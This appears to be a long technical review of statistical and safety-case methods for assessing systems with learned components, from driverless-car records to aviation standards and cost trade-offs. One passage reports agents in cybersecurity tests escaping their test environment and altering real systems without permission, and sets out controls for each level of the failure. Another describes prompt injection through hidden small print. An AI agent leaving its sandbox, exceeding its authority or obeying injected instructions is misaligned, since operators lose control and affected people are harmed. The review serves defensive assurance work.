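Even 100 million miles without a death would be compatible with a death rate well above the human one. That distance is, however, enough to be informative about injuries. If injuries were independent of one another, drivers with the human injury rate would cause 62 or fewer over that distance less than 5% of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence of safer driving on comparable roads. But injuries are not independent, because one crash often injures several people.

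### When a trend disappears

This kind of clustering widens every interval, sometimes enough that an apparent trend could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues found this for Waymo's apparent improvement when they reanalyzed California's records of disengagements, the occasions when a test car left autonomous mode.

The usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes independent events. Under that assumption, the 95% interval for the monthly change in Waymo's rate ran from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 0.1%, so the evidence for a trend was already weak. The actual variance was about twice what the model predicts. Allowing for this multiplies the standard error by about √2 and widens the interval to between a fall of 5% and a rise of 1%.

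Pony AI's counts varied three times as much as the model predicts, but its rate fell so steeply, by about 14% a month, that the trend remained after the correction. Zoox showed no clear trend, though it had driven too little for that to mean much.

The correction makes the interval reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't explain the extra variance, which may have come from clusters of bad months or from changes in the fleet or its routes. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's record justified continued monitoring but not a claim of progress.

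Even a clear fall in disengagements would not have shown that the cars were becoming safer. A disengagement occurs only when a human takes control or the software hands it over, so the count omits dangerous driving that neither interrupted. Zhao and colleagues also argue against basing safety decisions on extrapolated disengagement trends, though they consider such forecasts useful for planning.

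### The worst prior that fits the evidence

If road tests alone cannot establish a very low death rate, an evaluator has to use other evidence, such as simulations or the design of a safety subsystem. A prior can represent that evidence, but few people could defend a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator states only what they can justify, for example "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is below 0.01%". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence after the test.

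When no test fails, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a worst prior that is easy to describe. It puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.01%, the highest rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above the required limit of 0.1%, because a service that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean tests, the guaranteed confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

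Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the rate that it refers to, and p is the required limit. The next table shows how many clean tests bring this confidence to 95%. The letters column uses the limits above. The miles column takes the human death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the developers' goal:

| Prior confidence in the stricter rate | Letters | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |
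| 50% | 3,270 | 273 million |
| 80% | 1,731 | 144 million |
| 90% | 830 | 69 million |
| Classical method, no prior | 2,995 | 275 million |

The classical method is too demanding for an evaluator with strong prior evidence and too lenient for one with little. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing a driverless car needs to a feasible amount.

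If one death occurs, the distance required rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the classical method. The increase is so large because the theorem also needs a lowest conceivable failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. After a death, the worst prior is the one that puts the whole 90% at that rate. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts very heavily against the evaluator's optimism. An evaluator with more detailed evidence could rule out such an extreme prior, but would have to justify doing so.

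The argument therefore depends on where the 80% or 90% comes from. For conventional software, it may come from the possibility that the program contains no faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this can apply to a learned model, because its failures are too easy to find. Zhao and colleagues instead seek it in the simple subsystems around the model, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the insurer, such a subsystem could be a fixed rule that blocks any payment to a bank account not on the customer's record.

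A good development process is weaker evidence. If a method has succeeded on all n projects so far and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds on the next one at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is only 92%, and this assumes that the eleventh project resembles the others.

The worst-case prior also depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the probability that a system will handle a given number of future demands without failure. Suppose the insurer has 80% prior confidence and 1,731 clean letters, and asks how likely it is that the next 1,000 letters will also be clean. The most damaging place for the doubtful 20% is now a rate of about 0.06%, which is low enough that the system could pass the first 1,731 letters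 but high enough that it could fail in the next 1,000. The guaranteed chance is 87.1%. Reusing the earlier prior, with its 20% at 0.1%, would give 87.8%, which is slightly optimistic. The difference is small here, but it shows that an evaluator cannot use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

All these calculations assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure directly follows another failure. According to Salako and Muhammad, small departures from independence can change the results substantially.

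### From uncertain parameters to an uncertain verdict

When an evaluator predicts a system's reliability from its parts, the uncertainty about each part carries over to the verdict. The insurer's product rule gave 93.1%, which appears to satisfy a requirement that 93% of letters come out right. But suppose that the reader's 98% comes from 500 test letters and the router's 95% from 1,000. With uniform priors for both, and with independent failures, the evaluator can draw thousands of plausible pairs of rates, multiply each pair, and count how often the product exceeds the requirement:

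| Requirement | Probability that the service meets it | With ten times as many test letters |
|---|---|---|
| 92% of letters right | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 93% of letters right | 44% | 61% |

Although the point estimate meets the 93% requirement, the service is slightly more likely to miss the requirement than to meet it. More testing settles whether the service meets the 92% requirement, but it barely reduces the uncertainty about the 93% requirement because the service performs so close to that limit.

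*Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) applies this idea to a simulated agent that has to check its own plans. The agent moves on a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles. Each move may fail and take it in the opposite direction, and the agent estimates how often this happens from only ten observed moves. A plan is acceptable if the agent would hit fewer than three obstacles in at least 90% of attempts. The algorithm draws a failure rate from the posterior, simulates the plan once with that rate, and records whether the plan met the requirement. It repeats this until it can accept or reject the plan with 95% confidence.

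The share of wrong verdicts stayed within the intended 5%, both for accepted plans and for rejected ones. A version that used only the observed failure rate accepted too many bad plans. For example, if none of the ten observed moves fails, the observed rate is zero, and every plan that avoids the obstacles on paper looks perfectly safe. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next three moves all succeed is only 11/14, or 79%. Belzner and Gabor call their experiment a toy example and note that the error rates may depend on the prior.

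Their measure averages over everything the agent does not know, so a result of 90% could describe either a plan that works nine times out of ten or one that has a 90% chance of always working and a 10% chance of never working. The two plans are equally risky for a single journey, but an insurer that handles 1,000 letters a day needs to distinguish between them. It should therefore calculate the probability that the true rate meets the limit, as in the table above.

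An evaluator can also update such a probability while the system runs. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calls this probability an assurance measure and demonstrates it on an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. The claim is that the aircraft is within two metres of the line. A dynamic Bayesian network, which is a Bayesian network with a copy of its variables for each moment, combines the camera image, the neural network's latest estimates and a check for unusual images to calculate a probability for each range of positions, now and for the next two seconds. In one test, the claim had a probability of about 95%. If the probability of being more than two metres from the line reaches 30%, the claim no longer counts as assured, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. Engineers chose 30%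 to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

One version of the neural network had not been trained on midday overcast skies. In simulated taxiing under those conditions, it detected only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was too far from the line. The assurance measure detected 99% of them, but also raised false alarms in 20% of the safe moments. The 30% threshold therefore separated safe from unsafe positions well in that simulator. Someone would have to check separately whether the claim is true 95% of the time when the measure is 95%.

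### What no interval covers

Every bound and posterior so far describes the uncertainty that remains if the test was sound. If the test was flawed, more of the same testing makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer.

An unrepresentative sample is the most common problem. If the 3,000 clean letters include no phone photographs, which make up 5% of the real post, the failure rate for all letters could be as high as 5.1%. Driverless fleets have the same problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks cover all American roads, weather and vehicles, so a fleet that drives only in a few sunny cities needs a benchmark from those cities.

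Wrong labels are harder to notice. If the clerk who checks the test results overlooks half of all wrong payments, a test of 3,000 letters that finds no errors supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of wrong payments, instead of 0.1%. If the clerk relies on the same outdated customer list as the service, both make the same mistakes, and the test cannot detect them. Some disagreement between competent clerks is unavoidable, and Bensalem and colleagues treat it as part of an error that no amount of model training can remove.

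Littlewood and Strigini suggest including such doubts by estimating the probability that an assumption holds and counting the system as failing if the assumption is false. If the evaluator has a posterior confidence of 95% but is only 90% sure that the labels are sound, they can defend a confidence of 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Three million more letters with the same labels could not raise this above 90% unless the evaluator also checked the labels, for example by having a second clerk work from a different source.

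The requirement may also be the wrong one. The insurer's limit applies only to payments made to the wrong person. A valid claim that the router labels as advertising leads to no payment, so a service that threw away one claim in ten this way could still get a perfect score on the test.

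## How is the safety of a system with a learned component argued?

A misclassification probability measures how often a component errs, but safety concerns harm, which also depends on what the rest of the system does with the error and on who is nearby. If the insurer's router sends a letter to the wrong department, the customer usually loses a day, but the same error could lead to a death if the letter reports a smell of gas in an insured flat.

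A reliable component can be unsafe. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for traffic lights. Labelling a red light green endangers people, while labelling a green light red only holds up traffic. A classifier that mislabels 0.1% of lights, always labelling red as green, is more dangerous than one that mislabels 1%, always labelling green as red.

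Harm can also occur when no single part seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions or events in the system's setting that can lead to harm, such as an underwater robot coming too close to a gas pipe. A fault tree is a diagram that traces such an event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case for safety, and British regulation requires one for nuclear plants.

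### From a hazard to a target for the classifier

Dong and colleagues work through a safety case that runs from a whole vehicle down to single camera images. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and then docks by itself. A neural network, YOLOv3, recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. The team first listed the mission's goals: the vehicle should recognise every object due for inspection, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from the equipment and dock safely.

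They then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A group of experts takes each flow of data between components and asks what would happen if it deviated as described by guide words such as "too late", "no value" or "wrong value". For example, a misclassification can send a wrong value from the object detector to the path planner, which can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The experts proposed remedies including acoustic guidance and staying as far away as possible whenever the classifier is uncertain. Remedies can create new safety requirements, so the team repeats the study with those added.

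A HAZOP entry often mixes several causes with several consequences, so the team writes out each chain of events separately, such as the one from a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance. Each chain becomes a path in a fault tree. Where paths meet, an OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means all of them must happen.

If the events in the tree have probabilities, a limit for the classifier can be calculated from a limit for the vehicle. Suppose the operator accepts that the vehicle comes too close in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with equipment. Thruster and control faults account for 0.4 in 1,000, which leaves 0.6 in 1,000 for recognition errors. If the vehicle also has sonar, and a classifier error brings it too close only when the sonar fails too, an AND gate joins the two failures. If the sonar fails in 5% of encounters,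 the classifier may be wrong in up to 0.0006 / 0.05 = 1.2% of encounters.

That division assumes that the failures are independent. A cable half buried in sand may be hard for both the camera and the sonar to detect. If the sonar fails in 30% of the encounters that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier's limit drops to 0.2%.

Dong and colleagues did not arrive at such a number. They review several legal principles for deciding how safe is safe enough. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators require a new medical device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For the underwater vehicle, they favour a comparison with human divers or remote operators, but they point to a lack of data on how often those fail and urge the industry to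 collect it. Without a limit at the top of the tree, the classifier has no target to meet, so the study demonstrates a method but does not establish whether this vehicle is safe enough.

The written safety case follows the same route down:

| Claim | What supports it | What someone must also justify |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is acceptably safe | It meets all its safety requirements | The requirements are complete and valid |
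| It meets the numerical requirements | Each component meets its share | The fault tree is adequate |
| The object detector is safe enough | It classifies, locates and tracks objects reliably, and in time | These four functions cover what matters |
| It classifies reliably enough | The misclassification probability is below the required bound, at a stated confidence | The estimate's assumptions hold |

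Dong and colleagues develop only the classification branch and leave location, timing and tracking for later work. For each object, they count only the image in which it first becomes visible, so that they can treat the images as independent.

### Estimating the misclassification probability

An ordinary test counts errors on a sample of inputs. Dong and colleagues wanted to include what happens around each input as well, because a neural network can change its answer after a tiny change to an image. Their method has four steps:

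1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. To find a suitable size, measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input in use falls into cell i. This is the operational profile, which they obtain by fitting a smooth curve to the collected data.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and find the share λᵢ that the network misclassifies. A low share means that the network is robust there.
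4. Add up the shares, weighted by the profile:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

The result λ is the probability of misclassifying a random input. Suppose three cells receive 70%, 25% and 5% of inputs, and the network misclassifies 0.1%, 1% and 20% of the inputs in them. Then λ is 1.3%. A plain average over the cells would give 7.0%, because it counts the rare, difficult cell as heavily as the others.

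Each of the underwater vehicle's images consists of 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each), and no computer could go through every cell of a space that large. The team therefore used a second neural network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the profile from those. They then tested only a random sample of small regions around real images.

The next table compares the results with ordinary test errors. Adversarial training means training the network on images that an algorithm has altered to fool it.

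| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | Ordinary | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the two measures favour different networks. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated λ by more than two thirds. A team that expects clean images like those in the test set should prefer the ordinary network. If the camera adds noise that resembles the random changes within a cell, the adversarially trained network may be better.

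The same training had mixed effects on the vehicles. On the underwater vehicle, it improved the estimated misclassification probability but lowered the detector's mean average precision in tests from 0.92 to 0.85. On a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable.

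### What the estimate takes for granted

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and are frank about their weaknesses:

| Assumption | Their own doubts |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different right answers are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | New data may show that the distance is smaller |
| The collected data follow the operational profile | Teams often collect similar amounts of every class, whatever the mix in use |
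| All inputs in a cell have the same right answer | With an imperfect estimate of the distance, some cells contain two labels |
| In every cell, the network does better than random guessing | There may be regions where it does much worse |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Real variation, for example in lighting, may follow another pattern |
| The estimates for the cells are independent | This is hard to justify and mainly keeps the mathematics manageable |
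| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of regions | This requires reliable estimates of the profile and of robustness |

The fourth assumption may be the most dangerous for a safety case. A cell without any collected data has no known right answer, so the method uses the majority vote of the network's own predictions instead. If the network makes the same mistake on every input in such a cell, the method counts the cell as free of errors. The square in the table has 62,500 cells, so 10,000 data points would leave at least 52,500 empty. Dong and colleagues suggest paying people to label inputs from suspicious regions, which requires finding those regions first.

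The results also give reason for caution. If the test data follow the operational profile, the ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of λ, so the two columns should roughly agree. A digit classifier with a λ of 0.05% should then get about five of the 10,000 test digits wrong, but this one got about 235 wrong. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to a very uneven profile. In that case, the test digits do not follow the profile, and someone has to show which of the two resembles real use.

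The stated precision is also doubtful. For the points in the square, the upper confidence bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The printed formula gives that bound only if the values in the paper's variance column are standard deviations. If they are variances, as labelled, the bound would be about 0.88%. Even a correct bound would not account for errors in the profile or the labels.

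The team also checked the method on a medical model with 11 inputs, where it agreed with a simulation of 100,000 random samples. This supports the calculation, but the simulation drew its inputs in the same way, so it could not test whether real patients vary like that. Dong and colleagues doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. They may have been right in 2021, but a safety case still has to justify each row of the table for its own system.

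### One agent failure at four levels

A fault tree needs a list of components and a failure probability for each. The list is hard to write for an agent that chooses its own steps, and most of the probabilities are missing. Pan and colleagues note that reports of agent incidents rarely record how much the agents were used. Such reports can therefore show what goes wrong, but not how often. Pan and colleagues instead sort causes into four levels and say that a serious incident may involve all of them.

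Its main example comes from cybersecurity tests in which agents got out of their test environment and affected real systems, while the usual safeguards were reduced or off. The table traces that failure and adds a control for each level from those the paper recommends:

| Level | What went wrong | A control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The agent found a network route out of the test environment | Block every destination that is not on an approved list |
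| 2. Operational loop | It kept going after it had left the environment | Check the stopping conditions before each step |
| 3. Agent's conduct | It changed real systems without permission | Have a separate program compare each action with what the task allows |
| 4. Network and governance | Oversight of the test environment was too weak | Watch traffic across the boundary and isolate the agent automatically |

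Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. At level 2, the analyst asks whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and at level 3, whether its actions stayed within its authority. An agent could pass every check it was given and still exceed its authority if the designer forgot one.

The placement at level 1 is debatable. The model did not malfunction by finding a route, and the faulty component was arguably the network that had one. Either way, retraining the model would not close the route. Pan and colleagues do not test whether two analysts would assign the same incident to the same levels, so the scheme is better for finding missing controls than for counting failures.

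For control at level 3, they recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and giving the agent as little authority as an untrusted account. The written rules must also be enforced as permissions that the agent cannot change, like the fixed limit on the insurer's payments.

They also warn against judging safety by the number of violations alone. Like the safety score for agents described earlier, their measure of risk multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity. Suppose one agent breaks a rule on 1% of letters at an average cost of $20, and another on 0.01% at an average cost of $50,000. The second agent breaks rules a hundred times less often, but its expected cost per letter is $5, compared with $0.20 for the first. The second agent would probably break no rules in a short test, so it would look safer.

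### What standards ask of an architecture

Dong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of the difficulty to learned components getting their behaviour from data. Certifiers of aircraft software expect to trace source code back to a requirement, but nobody can do that for the weights of a neural network.

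Several documents now address the problem. These four come from the car industry and from work on autonomous systems:

| Document | Scope | What it asks for | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Find the conditions, such as low sun, in which a system without any fault can cause harm, and change the design or restrict its use | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles that use AI | Derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and choose architectural measures to meet them | 2024 |
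| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Write a safety case for the whole product | First edition 2020 |
| AMLAS, from the University of York | Learned components in any industry | Start from the system's safety requirements and argue that data, training, testing and deployment satisfy them | 2021 |

These documents complement one another. Following ISO 21448, the insurer would look for kinds of letter that the router sends to the wrong place even when it has no bug. AMLAS would help the insurer argue that the router meets its requirements, but it depends on someone having derived those requirements correctly from the whole service. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), whose safety-case templates influenced the underwater study, count UL 4600 among the approaches that set goals and let the developer decide how to meet them. Architects can then choose their own design, but they have to justify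 it themselves.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, bears more directly on architecture. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI used to design safety functions. If the underwater vehicle relies on its classifier to keep its distance, the AI is inside the safety function. If a conventional sonar circuit enforces the distance instead, the classifier is part of the protected equipment, and much of the safety evidence can concern the sonar.

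TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and imposes no requirements. A three-part successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC registered the part that contains them in May 2024. According to the ISO/IEC proposal for the second part, it will give guidance that includes architectures. The third part, a set of examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

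Aviation has the strictest approach. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have worked since 2019 on a joint document, ARP6983 / ED-324. According to their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only models that learned from labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. Developers must still assess the hazards of each aircraft function. They cannot use the document for a component whose failure would be serious enough to require assurance level A or B, the two strictest.

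This limit constrains the architecture. A designer who wants a neural network in a more critical function would have to rearrange the system, for instance by adding a conventional backup, so that the network's failure has milder consequences. The draft also defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers assure the constituent as one unit.

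The document's target publication date has slipped from June 2026 to 31 December 2026. The 2025 slides gave the earlier date, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the document as a draft, with supporting reports due in June 2027.

The European regulator, EASA, is also still developing its rules. It published the second issue of its guidance, the AI concept paper, in March 2024, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third issue for the phase that ends in 2027. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*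 (2026) described the agency as moving towards requirements for specific domains. An aircraft maker that designs a learned component now has to work from drafts and agree the details with the regulator.

### Does numerical confidence belong in an assurance case?

A safety case can include numbers about the system, such as "the classifier errs on at most 0.2% of objects", and numbers about the argument, such as "we are 90% sure that this claim is true". The main dispute is over the numbers about the argument.

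Describing the system with numbers has broad support. Dong and colleagues argue that the apparent randomness of learned components makes explicit probabilities necessary, and Delseny and colleagues list probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges for certification. The aviation slides treat a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they too rely on statistical evidence, since they equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and an accepted level of error.

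Bloomfield and colleagues offer a way to organise doubts about a safety argument. They call these doubts defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recorded collision. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as tests that covered too few conditions. The evaluator can assign a confidence to the claim, assess the doubts and then revise the confidence, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe the rules for revising it as very much a research topic. In many situations, they expect evaluators to deal with each doubt until it no longer matters and then call the confidence "adequate".

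A number can reveal a large disagreement that the word "adequate" would hide, since one reviewer may mean 80% by it and another 99.9%. Numbers also let the operator compare doubts and spend money on the biggest one.

Confidence in individual claims is hard to combine into confidence in the whole safety case. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the evaluator is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is 60%. If at most one can be false, it is 50%, and if they are all true or all false together, it is 95%. Tests can measure how often components fail together, but nobody can run a comparable experiment to find out whether "the list of hazards is complete" and "the clerks' labels are sound" tend to be false together. And if the experts overlooked a hazard, the safety case contains no claim about it that could be given a confidence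 figure.

Numbers are therefore well justified where someone could collect data that would change them. The bound on the classifier's errors meets this condition, as long as the safety case also states the confidence level and the assumptions. The adequacy of the fault tree barely meets it, if at all. An expert's "90% sure" about the tree can help a team decide what to examine next, but multiplying it into a final probability of safety would make a guess look like a measurement. A reviewer learns more from a written list of the doubts about the tree, with the team's reason for considering each one settled.

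## How are speed, cost, security, fairness and maintainability evaluated and traded off?

A router that gets 97% of letters right may still be a bad choice if it takes a minute per letter, costs more than the clerk it replaces or makes most of its mistakes on one group of customers. Engineers have long measured such properties, but learned components change what the measures have to capture:

| Attribute | What a learned component changes | Measure that fits |
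|---|---|---|
| Speed | Response time varies with the length of the input and the output | Tail latency, such as the time within which 95% of letters finish |
| Cost | Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones | Cost per correctly completed letter |
| Energy | Consumption depends on how many requests share a chip | Energy per letter or page, over all stages |
| Security | Ordinary-looking text can carry an attack | Share of attacks that succeed against the whole system |
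| Fairness | Errors can concentrate in groups that were rare in the training data | Error rate for each group, and the differences between them |
| Maintainability | A change to one part can alter the behaviour of others | Hours per change, including retesting everything it affects |

### Speed, cost and energy

Average latency is a poor guide to the slowest responses, so engineers also report percentiles such as p99, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Slow responses matter most when a task needs many calls. If 1% of calls are slow, an agent that makes 20 calls in a row will hit at least one slow call on about 18% of its tasks.

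A model with a lower price per call can cost more overall once the cost of correcting its mistakes is included. Suppose a small model costs $0.01 per letter and gets 90% right, a large one costs $0.05 and gets 97% right, and a clerk spends $2 correcting each mistake. A completed letter then costs $0.21 on average with the small model and $0.11 with the large one.

Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2026), in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*, ran small models on a single graphics chip to extract data from documents and measured their energy use. One text model used 39.5 milliwatt-hours (mWh) per page when it handled one request at a time, 9.8 with ten requests together and 6.9 with sixty. Batching did not reduce accuracy. The insurer could batch its post overnight, but filling a batch at quiet times would make the first customers wait.

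The measurement also has to include every stage. A neural text recogniser used about 17 times as much energy to read the page as a classical one, and no design that used the neural recogniser achieved one of the best combinations of accuracy and energy use. Walser and colleagues used software to estimate part of the consumption and expect the true figures to be higher, so their comparisons are more trustworthy than their absolute numbers.

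### Attacks and uneven errors

A reliability test samples letters from the operational profile, but an attacker chooses what to send. For example, a customer could use small print to hide an instruction to approve the claim, an attack known as prompt injection. *SoK* (2025), a survey of protective checks for language models, distinguishes the share of attacks that get past the check from the share that succeed against the whole system. The share that succeed can be lower, because the model may still refuse an attack that gets past the check.

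Either rate covers only the attacks the testers tried and understates what an attacker can do by trying repeatedly. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attacker can send 50 letters, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

Fairness needs to be measured separately for each group because an average can hide complete failure for one of them. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, imagine a cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but fails on every question about one type of drug interaction. It would still meet a 99% overall target. They propose setting a minimum for each group instead, but they argue from algebra and did not measure any real groups.

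Suppose 5% of the insurer's letters come from people who write English as a second language. A router that sends 70% of those letters and 96.3% of the others to the right place is 95% accurate overall. A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain only about 50 from this group, so the 70% figure would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The insurer should therefore add extra letters from the group to the test. It should also make a separate confusion matrix for each group.

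### Entanglement and the effort of change

An architect estimates how easy a conventional system is to modify by counting the modules a change touches and the hours each one needs. In a system with learned components, a change can also alter parts that nobody edited, which engineers call entanglement.

It happens even in a very simple model. Suppose the insurer trains a model to predict how long a clerk will need for a letter, and it learns to allot 2 minutes per page plus 3 per attachment. Then the scanning department stops counting attachments. If letters average one attachment for every two pages, a retrained model will predict 3.5 minutes per page. The weight for pages has risen by 75% although nothing about the pages has changed. A neural network may have millions of weights, too many for anyone to work out such shifts by hand.

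Components become entangled in the same way when one learns from another's output, as the router does from the reader's text. Suppose a new reader takes 8 hours to install and 4 to test, with a 30% chance that the router does worse on its text and needs 40 hours of retraining. The average is 24 hours, but the job will take either 12 or 52. A maintainability estimate should state both possible times and the probability of retraining.

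Some dependencies are hidden in the data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to read bank cheques, using only examples dated 2024. The model reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the team's own test. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong fields. On 400 cheques from another source, the score fell to 0.59, and the model gave every cheque the same date in 2024.

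Architects worried about coupling before language models became common components. In *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, Serban and Visser (2021) reviewed 42 articles, interviewed 10 practitioners, surveyed 48 architects and compiled 20 challenges. The interviewees rated continuous retraining as having the greatest impact on architecture and also placed component coupling near the top. Common remedies were separate modules and standard interfaces. These help with the code but do less about entanglement, because an interface can specify the format of the reader's text but can't correct mistakes in it.

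The surveyed architects named scalability and hardware among the main influences on their decisions, while privacy and security ranked very low, which Serban and Visser called a cause for concern. The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because few of the models in use in 2021 would have followed an instruction hidden in a document they were processing.

### A catalogue of 85 effects

*Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems* (Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab, 2025) reviews 206 papers to find out how improving one quality attribute affects others. It identifies 11 common attributes: functional suitability, resource efficiency, accuracy, usability, reliability, security, maintainability, portability, explainability, fairness and data quality. It also identifies 16 tactics, such as distributed training and keeping a human in the loop, and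 85 "potential quality trade-offs".

That label is overstated, since 53 of the 85 effects in their matrix of tactics and attributes are positive, 22 are negative and 10 are mixed. Of the positive effects, 19 are the tactic's intended purpose, such as encryption improving security.

The negative effects are more useful for an architect to know about, and they are usually easy to explain. Automated bias mitigation improves fairness but can lower accuracy, because a pattern can be both unfair and informative. If the insurer removes postcodes from the router's input because they correlate with ethnic origin, it also removes evidence that a letter about water damage comes from a flooded street.

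Encryption protects data, but encrypting and decrypting it takes time and computing power. Some schemes let a model compute on data without decrypting it. These schemes typically support only simple arithmetic, so the model has to approximate its other functions and may lose a little accuracy.

Maintainability can conflict with security. Packaging a model in a container with all the software it needs makes the model easier to update and move. But it also gives attackers more places to start, because containers share a machine's resources and each brings its own copies of software libraries, which may have known flaws.

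The catalogue is weak evidence about any particular system. One paper was enough for an entry, and each entry gives only the direction of an effect, so a 1% slowdown looks the same as a tenfold one. The matrix has 160 cells because the team found no general tactic for functional suitability. Of these, 75 are empty for lack of evidence, which does not mean that there is no effect. Four engineers reviewed the list of tactics, but only the three authors checked the matrix, and they made no changes.

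In *Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps*, Indykov (2025) added a study of four companies and concluded that improving one attribute usually has side effects on others. An evaluator can use the catalogue to identify possible trade-off points for an ATAM session, but still has to measure the size of the trade-offs.

### One large model or a cascade?

A cascade sends each request to a small model and passes it on to a large one if the small model seems unsure. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, compared the options on 75,000 search queries from a photo-management system, half of them reserved for the final test. Costs are relative to the small model, and the last column adds a correction:

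| Design | F1 | Reported cost | Cost with every call counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.847 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cascade | 0.91 | 2.08 | 2.61 |
| Large model alone | 0.932 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

Kotte reports that the cascade saves 31% of the cost, with a 95% interval of 27% to 35%. But for queries that reach the large model, the cost formula includes only the large model's call, even though the small model has to answer first so that its uncertainty can be measured. The reported cost implies that about 53% of queries reached the large model. Counting both calls for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

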